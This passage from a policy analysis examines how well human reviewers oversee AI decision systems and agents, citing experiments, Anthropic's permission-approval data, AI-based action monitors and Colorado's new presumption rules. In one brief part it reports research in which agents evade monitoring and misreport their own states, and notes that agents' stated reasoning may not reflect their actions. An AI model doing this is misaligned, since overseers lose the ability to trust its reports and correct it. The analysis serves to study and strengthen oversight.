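The Swedish breast-screening trial is the strongest evidence that a measure of this kind works. Software scored the mammograms for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Sánchez reports that cancers were found between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with this arrangement and 1.76 with standard double reading. The arrangement therefore did not miss more cancers, although a person still looked at every image.

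In the example with 1,000 outputs, nobody checks 800 of them, and those 800 contain 40 errors. The people affected may disproportionately belong to a group that the software confidently misjudges. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the decisions about them would also count as solely automated. The EDPS suggests checking more of the risky or uncertain cases while still sampling widely enough to reveal differences between groups. A random sample of the confident decisions would show how often the software is confidently wrong.

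Reviewers seem to want this kind of sorting. Faas and colleagues held workshops with twelve people who had grading experience, and every group designed a way to sort or filter the answers. One participant wanted to begin where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". One design had a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, so that people would stop regrading everything. The sample was small, and nobody tested whether the designs helped people find more errors. Some participants also wanted the AI to behave like a friendly colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias.

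### Which measures could become rules

Most of these measures need something from both the provider and the deployer.

| Measure | What the provider controls | What the deployer controls | Case for a legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on real failures | Examples of known errors | Training staff and repeating it | Good, if it covers each main type of failure |
| Accountability for accuracy | Records of who decided what | Feedback, targets and rewards | Fairly good |
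| Judging first | Hiding the output until the reviewer has answered | Time to judge each case twice | Weak, because results conflict |
| Explanations | Their content and form | Access to records for checking them | Weak, except for reasons that reviewers can check |
| Seeded errors | A safe way to insert and withdraw them | Choice of cases and feedback | Good for image screening, promising elsewhere |
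| Caseload limits | An estimate of how long a proper check takes | Staffing and quotas | Good in principle, but no general number |
| Review of uncertain cases only | Accurate confidence scores | The threshold and a sample of the rest | Weak where everyone is entitled to a review |

Most of the better-supported measures depend more on the deployer than on the provider, but the AI Act's explicit duty on automation bias falls on the provider. Lawmakers could act on this evidence by requiring deployers to train reviewers on the system's own failures and to tell each reviewer regularly how accurate their decisions have been. Neither measure would be very expensive, and neither seems likely to make reviewers much less effective.

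The rules should also limit caseloads, because no other measure can help reviewers who don't have time to open the file. The experiments don't establish how many cases a reviewer can safely handle, but a law could require the deployer to time some careful reviews and base the limit on the results.

Rules that prescribe a screen design are riskier. A requirement to explain every output could force providers to add explanations that make wrong outputs more convincing. A rule that narrowed what reviewers may do could also weaken one reason for having them, which is to make a person responsible for what the system does. *Don't blame me* describes this as a dilemma, because restricting reviewers may make a system safer but leave them with less genuine responsibility.

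## Oversight of generative AI and autonomous agents

Oversight laws best suit systems like those that rank job applicants, where a recruiter has one score per applicant to check and a CV to check it against. Generative AI instead produces text, such as a summary of each CV. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task. It may search websites, edit files, run code and send messages, taking hundreds of actions before it reports back.

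### No single output to approve

Suppose the recruiter's software writes a 200-word assessment of each applicant. If it leaves out a qualification, the text still reads well, and the recruiter can find the gap only by reading the CV, which the employer bought the software to avoid. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that there is often no single correct version to compare such texts with. They also cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

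With an agent, the reviewer has to check actions as well as text. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. The screen showed every action, with summaries and screenshots. When asked to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, participants working with the agent got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, the log listed three items added to a shopping basket that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

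The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one, they usually still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

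In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests, but in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but they had to think of that test themselves. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how many errors reviewers would catch in other work.

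### The five abilities, applied to an agent

The employer might replace its ranking software with an agent that reads the 300 applications, looks up applicants' published work, books interviews and emails rejections. Article 14(4) of the AI Act would still require the system to enable the recruiter to do five things, but most of them would become harder.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) links the ability to understand and monitor a system to the ability to inspect the agent. The recruiter would need to know which accounts and tools the agent can use, and to have a record of its actions, which should not depend on the agent's own reports. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites research in which agents learned to evade monitoring and misreport their own states.

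**Remaining aware of automation bias.** An agent that keeps asking for permission creates a form of automation bias called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A warning given with the first request may have little effect by the hundredth.

**Interpreting the output.** The recruiter has to understand the agent's final report and the steps behind it. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The recruiter should therefore check the sent emails as well as the agent's summary of them.

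A human overseer can override some AI actions only before they happen, because they cannot be reversed afterwards. A recruiter, for example, can move someone back up a ranked list but cannot unsend a rejection. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, an online discussion hosted by the European Commission, one commenter, Royce Priem, observes that organisations can usually show that someone overrode a system, but not that the action was still reversible then.

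If the recruiter stops the agent while it is moving interviews between two calendars, some applicants may end up with no interview. The system therefore needs a way to finish or undo partly completed work when it is stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers have the authority to pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken effect.

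### What people do when an agent asks permission

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

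These figures, like any agreement rate, do not show whether users looked before approving, since most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they are willing to disagree with it, although someone may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

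Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people protecting their own company's database might be more careful. But the result is still worrying for employers that rely on step-by-step approval, because the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

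Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to actively monitoring the work. That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean the user caught an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The data do not show how many turns users should have interrupted but didn't.

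Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is probably an overestimate because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. People appeared to be involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), although their help may matter more in complex tasks.

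### Every action, a stop button, or selected actions

If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each needs 30 seconds of review, an hour of its work takes 100 minutes to review. The employer could hire a second reviewer or slow the agent to 120 actions an hour. If the employer does neither, a lone reviewer working without breaks has 18 seconds to decide on each action.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person for approval satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It is doubtful that this satisfies even the letter, since the article requires *effective* oversight. Anthropic also advises lawmakers against requiring approval of every action. Although the company would benefit commercially if lawmakers followed this advice, the arithmetic supports it.

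Monitoring with a stop function removes the queue, so the person can ignore routine steps and look for signs that the whole task is going wrong. But the agent acts every 18 seconds, so a harmful action may be complete before anyone notices, and long runs of correct work make it hard to stay alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence of how quickly vigilance fades.

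The third option is to require human approval only for irreversible or high-value actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that a person review those that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's load and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long.

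| Approach | Human time per hour of agent work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 200 actions | 100 minutes at thirty seconds each | The reviewer falls behind or stops reading |
| Monitor and stop | 60 minutes of watching | Harm may occur before the person reacts |
| Approve the irreversible 0.8% | 8 minutes at five minutes each | Nobody checks the steps that led to the action |

The 0.8% is the share of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's data, about half of which came from software engineering. Selective approval saves a lot of time only when serious actions are rare, and in hiring they would be common. If the agent rejects 290 of the 300 applicants, each rejection is a serious decision, and spending five minutes on each would take just over 24 hours.

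Oversight can also come too late. If the agent misreads the job description at the start and demands a qualification that the employer doesn't need, all 290 rejections may look justified. A recruiter would do better to check the criteria before the agent applies them.

Some software developers already work this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits on the agent beforehand, planned the task with it, monitored it live and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. Planning doesn't guarantee the result either, because an agent can depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then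 showing the person all the changes together. The hiring agent, for example, could hold its rejections until the evening, so that the recruiter could compare them and look for a pattern before any went out.

### When a general-purpose model enters hiring

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which is hard to do when a product is meant for almost any use. A recruiter, for example, might paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a shortlist instead of using a hiring product.

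According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this a presumption and warns that a provider that markets its system for recruitment may not escape it by excluding that use in its terms of service. The guidelines were open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so the final version may differ.

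If the provider does exclude hiring and the employer uses the chatbot for it anyway, Article 25 of the Act can make the employer the provider. The employer would then have to ensure that people can effectively oversee a system it did not design.

Employers can also buy hiring software that a vendor has built on another company's language model. The model may extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to examine this arrangement in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The vendor is responsible for making the hiring system comply with the Act, but may depend on the model's developer for the technical information it needs. Punzi and colleagues argue that gaps in this information can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system.

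For example, the model might lose part of a CV with an unusual layout. The recruiter would see a tidy profile with little experience and a low score, which would seem to confirm each other although both came from the same mistake. The software company can find this problem without knowing how the model works, by running CVs with known contents through the system and counting what goes missing. It can also show the recruiter the original CV beside the profile, though that helps only if the recruiter has time to read it.

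### AI that monitors AI

If people can't keep up with an agent, another AI system could check its actions first. Claude Code's automatic mode, which Anthropic made the default for many users in August 2026, uses a separate model to examine potentially risky actions and block those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. The agent then tries another approach, and a person takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The checking model cannot see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a dangerous action approved.

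Having an AI review actions first can greatly reduce the number of decisions left for people. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its AI reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. If a similar system flagged 4% of 200 actions an hour, a person would have eight to examine and could spend five minutes on each.

However, the person then relies on a second system that can also fail. Someone who sees only flagged actions can correct false alarms but not misses. When Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic describes the check as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

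But many human reviewers are not careful. In the experiment with paid testers, the AI check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. For an employer whose staff approve requests by habit, relying on the AI check is probably the smaller risk.

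That conclusion applies to recognisably dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a database. A check that works well on such commands may not protect job applicants, because an unfair rejection looks much like a fair one, and a second language model may share the biases of the first, especially if the same company trained both.

Article 14 also requires people to be able to oversee the system, so an AI check can support them but not replace them. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents" that would alert reviewers who seemed to be losing attention. In the online discussion, Remy Wehrung expects AI agents to verify that human oversight remains available and effective. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such agents can confirm that a review took place but cannot supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them.

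Reviewers may use AI even when their employer has not planned for it. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An employer in that position would believe it had a human check when it had a second, untested AI system.

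## Requiring proof that oversight is effective

An organisation can often satisfy an oversight law by appointing a reviewer, and it seldom has to show that the reviewer catches any errors. Some scholars and regulators want to require that evidence, and Colorado has adopted rules that partly do so.

### Evidence before an agency may use an algorithm

Green proposes assuming that human oversight of a government algorithm does not work unless the agency proves that it does. Green calls this institutional oversight because the leaders who adopt an algorithm would be accountable for it, not just the staff who check its outputs. The proposal covers high-stakes decisions and has two stages.

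In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, because their problems would remain even with greater accuracy or better reviewers. For other uses, whether the algorithm is justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with a higher standard of trustworthiness for higher-stakes decisions. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data.

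| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Green would allow more automation of some decisions than many oversight laws do, and warns that too much human involvement could make results worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows fixed rules. This fits the fact that a reviewer of an accurate system has far more correct outputs to change wrongly than errors to fix.

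DWP's fraud model would probably belong in the top left cell. Whether a request is fraudulent is a question of fact, so the decision needs fairly little discretion. But the model is hard to count as trustworthy, because it flags people of different nationalities at different rates and DWP withholds details about it. DWP would therefore need research showing that its staff decide better with the model than without it.

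Green describes how an agency could get such evidence. Researchers would first run cheap online experiments with members of the public to find out what mistakes people make when using the algorithm and to test remedies. They would then test the most promising arrangement on practitioners in a laboratory. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these experiments suggested that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it. The agency would then have to monitor how officials use the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities, because that use may change over time.

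An agency could pass such a test and still oversee the algorithm badly. Suppose benefits officials get ten minutes per claim in the experiment and catch most of the errors. If the agency later gives them two minutes, the result becomes weak evidence of how well they catch errors. An approval should therefore lapse if the agency's caseload becomes very different from the one it tested, though Green does not state this explicitly.

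In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency may use the algorithm. For local government, Green uses Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model. Departments there have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could publish the proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

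Public approval is a weaker safeguard than the experiments. People who claim benefits are usually a minority of voters, so a council might approve a popular crackdown on fraud even if the evidence showed that officials miss most false accusations. An agency that only has to answer comments can go ahead even if everyone objects. Still, a published justification would make it harder for leaders to blame a reviewer later, because they would have signed a document claiming that the reviewer could do the job.

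### Assuming that reviewers will fail

Johann Laux has proposed a related idea called institutionalised distrust. Democracies limit the power of officials because any official may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux argues that AI governance should treat human overseers the same way, with checks that include making them justify their decisions, appointing them for limited periods and having several people decide together. Collective decisions look like the riskiest of these checks because of social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group.

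The EDPS has suggested presuming that a decision is automated if reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations. Deciding what counts as heavy reliance is difficult. Reviewers agreeing with the system at a high rate is not enough to prove it, so the organisation would need a chance to show that its reviewers had examined the cases.

The UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose September 2026 report Crick describes, wants informed and independent reviewers. A department might cite a training course and a job description as proof that it has them. Better evidence would be decisions by reviewers who had the same file but different flags or scores, because reviewers who form their own view should mostly reach the same decision whatever the flag or score.

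### Colorado's presumption

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect. The new act, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision in any of seven fields, including employment, lending, insurance and public benefits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a tool does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's rules, by contrast, do not apply if a human reviewer meets three conditions.

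The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, which are quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). Under Rule 6.2, if an employer reviewed a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person "before or during the decision-making process", the state presumes that it influenced the hiring decision. An applicant therefore does not have to prove that the recruiter deferred to the score.

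The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes that this person:

- independently analysed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

Under Rule 6.3, the state presumes that AI scores mattered if a hiring manager saw them while deciding, even if the manager also reviewed work samples and interviewed every candidate. Evidence of that review can probably rebut the presumption. But if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

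The recruiter who spends twenty seconds on each of 300 applicants would probably fail this test. The recruiter has authority and perhaps expertise, but twenty seconds is hardly the time reasonably necessary to analyse a CV. If the employer kept no record of what the recruiter read, the presumption would stand even for applicants whose CVs the recruiter had studied. Colorado's rules count missing records against the employer, unlike many other laws, under which the applicant is mostly the one harmed.

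However, the presumption determines only whether the act applies to the tool, not whether the employer discriminated or chose badly. Rebutting it requires evidence about how the manager reached the decision, but doesn't require showing that the manager improved on the software's recommendations. Colorado's requirement is therefore closer to proof of meaningful involvement than to proof of effective oversight.

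The list also includes evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the tool's output. Under the attorney general's August draft, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the presumption would have applied only if the outcome was consistent with the output. That would have tied the presumption more closely to cases where the tool might have made a difference. But it would also have let an employer escape the presumption simply by disagreeing with the tool, whereas in the adopted version disagreement is only one piece of evidence.

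Seyfarth reports that the presumption in the August draft also covered outputs used to screen the decision-maker's data. Otherwise, an employer could get around the rule by hiding the score from the manager but using it to decide what the manager sees. In hiring, for example, a manager could study ten CVs carefully and never learn that software had discarded the other 290.

### The right to a human review

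An employer that cannot rebut the presumption may still use the tool but, according to Staney, must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what role the tool played. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, without help from AI.

If the employer rejects an applicant on 1 March, sends the notice on 31 March and receives a request for review the same day, it has until 15 May to complete the review. Somebody else may well have the job by then, so this kind of review would be more useful to a tenant contesting a deposit or a claimant whose benefit has stopped.

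Under the August draft, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the reviewer had to be trained and able to override the decision, and whenever feasible should not be the person who made it or one of their subordinates. The draft also included a test of whether a review is commercially reasonable, which suggests that cost may limit the right to review. The text of the draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would also have required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewer, so an employer that called its recruiter a safeguard would have had to tell applicants what the recruiter did.

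Many employers may need less staff time to accept the presumption than to rebut it. Reading 300 applications for ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If the employer instead keeps its hurried recruiter, rejects 290 people and one in twenty asks for a review, it has about 15 cases to reconsider. At half an hour each, they take seven and a half hours. Those 15 people would get a proper review, but the other 275 would get only a notice. Colorado's rules make a sham review less useful to the employer but don't necessarily improve the first review.

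### Objections and delays

Business groups have objected to the timetable and the breadth of the rules. AFSA (2026), a trade association of lenders, warned that its members might have as little as two months to find and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and build systems for documenting their work. The attorney general eventually adopted the rules six weeks before the act was due to take effect. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) noted in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding.

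The complaint about time is fair, since an employer that starts recording its reviews in January cannot document those from December. The case for narrowing the rules is weaker. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, wanted a threshold closer to California's. That would give employers certainty but also restore their incentive to add a nominal reviewer and argue that the law doesn't apply.

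Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay and testified at the October hearing. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so someone who suspects a sham review cannot use it to sue the employer. Firms also get 60 days to correct a violation.

The attorney general cannot enforce it yet either. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, which sued over the earlier law in April 2026. The rules were not yet final in early December, so there is no record of how employers respond to them.

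### What could count as proof

A regulator that wanted proof that oversight is effective, and not only proof of independent analysis, would have to measure errors. It would also have to assume that firms will try to look good. Each kind of evidence has a weakness that a firm could exploit.

| Evidence | How a firm could game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors caught | Plant obvious errors or warn reviewers about the test | Have an outsider choose realistic errors and mix in correct outputs |
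| Blind re-review of past cases | Choose a friendly second reviewer or reveal the first decision | Have an outsider draw the sample and remove the score and decision |
| Number of overrides | Override at random, or where it makes no difference | Check whether the overrides were right |
| Time spent per case | Leave files open on the screen | Compare the times with results on seeded errors |
| A judgement recorded before seeing the score | Enter a placeholder and change it later | Lock the entry and compare it with the final decision |

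Override counts are the easiest evidence to fake. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a manager who needs evidence that staff exercise independent judgment tells them to override 50. If they choose at random, they will fix about five errors and spoil about 45 correct outputs, so accuracy will fall from 90% to about 86%. An employer could also create a record of overrides without changing who gets hired, by inviting a few low-ranked applicants to interview and then rejecting them.

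Seeded errors give the most direct estimate of how many mistakes reviewers catch, but a useful estimate requires a lot of them. If the true detection rate is *h* and the test contains *n* seeded errors, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

If a reviewer catches 30% of errors, a test with 15 seeded errors estimates that rate to within about 23 percentage points either way, which is barely enough to distinguish a poor reviewer from a decent one. With 50 seeded errors the margin is about 13 points, and reducing it to five points takes more than 300. At ten minutes each, reviewing those would take more than 50 hours. A large employer could spread them over many reviewers, but it would then learn how well the group performs and not which reviewers need help.

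The test must also include outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. Good results on seeded errors prove little about kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

Re-reviewing real cases avoids the problem of inventing mistakes. It must include cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, since those contain the errors the reviewer missed. If a reviewer of 1,000 cases fixes 30 wrong outputs, misses 70 and wrongly changes 45 correct ones, an auditor who checks only the 75 overrides can find the 45 wrong changes but none of the 70 missed errors. A reviewer could also avoid such an audit by never overriding anything. Checking 100 of the 925 agreements at random would find seven or eight of the missed errors on average, provided the auditor recognises them.

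However, the auditor may not recognise them. An auditor who, like the first reviewer, catches 30% of errors and objects to 5% of correct decisions would find about two of the missed errors and wrongly object to about five correct decisions. Blind re-review therefore needs more time or better information than the original decision, and someone to settle disagreements.

Recording a judgement before seeing the score was one way for an employer to rebut the presumption in the August draft, according to Ogletree Deakins. Experiments have had mixed results on whether judging first improves decisions. Even if it doesn't, the record is useful evidence because it shows how often people changed their minds after seeing the score. Combined with a re-review, it can also show whether those changes improved their decisions.

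Time logs are cheap to keep. They can show that a reviewer spent too little time for a careful review, but they can't show that a longer review was careful. A regulator could use them to decide which firms to examine more closely.

### Small organisations and cases without a right answer

Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's act has no exemption for small organisations, and the act also covers nonprofits. A charity that hires twice a year could never run a test with 300 seeded errors, but it may not need one. If it gets 20 applications, somebody can spend ten minutes reading each one and keep brief notes, all in under three and a half hours. This would be decent evidence for rebutting the presumption.

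Small employers could let the software provider measure errors, since it can pool results from many customers. Under the August draft, developers would already have to include instructions for monitoring the tool, using aggregate data where appropriate. But pooled results describe the average customer, so the charity would still have to show that its own staff had comparable time and information. A large employer or government agency makes enough decisions to measure its own reviewers' errors, so it has less excuse not to. Re-reviewing 175 of 1,000 decisions, including all 75 overrides, adds only about a sixth to review time if each second review takes as long as the first.

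Some decisions have no agreed right answer, such as how long a prison sentence should be or which of two good applicants to hire. A detection rate means little for such decisions, but parts of them still involve facts. For example, an auditor can remove a qualification from the software's summary of a CV and see whether the recruiter notices.

An auditor can also measure the score's influence without deciding who deserves the job. Suppose 100 recruiters assess the same invented applicant, and half see a score of 71 while the others see 41. If 30 of the 50 who see the higher score offer an interview, but 10 of the 50 who see the lower score do, the higher score has raised the share of offers from 20% to 60%. Some influence is reasonable if the score usually contains useful information, so the regulator would have to decide how much is too much. But an employer with these results would struggle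 to claim that its recruiters decide independently of the score.

Written reasons could also serve as proof, especially if review is meant to give people a hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what human reviewers considered. Such records would help an applicant notice that nobody had read a reference, but they are easy to fake now that a language model can write a plausible paragraph about any file. An auditor could test for this by asking reviewers to explain, without notes, a few decisions they made that morning, which would be hard for anyone who had not opened the files.
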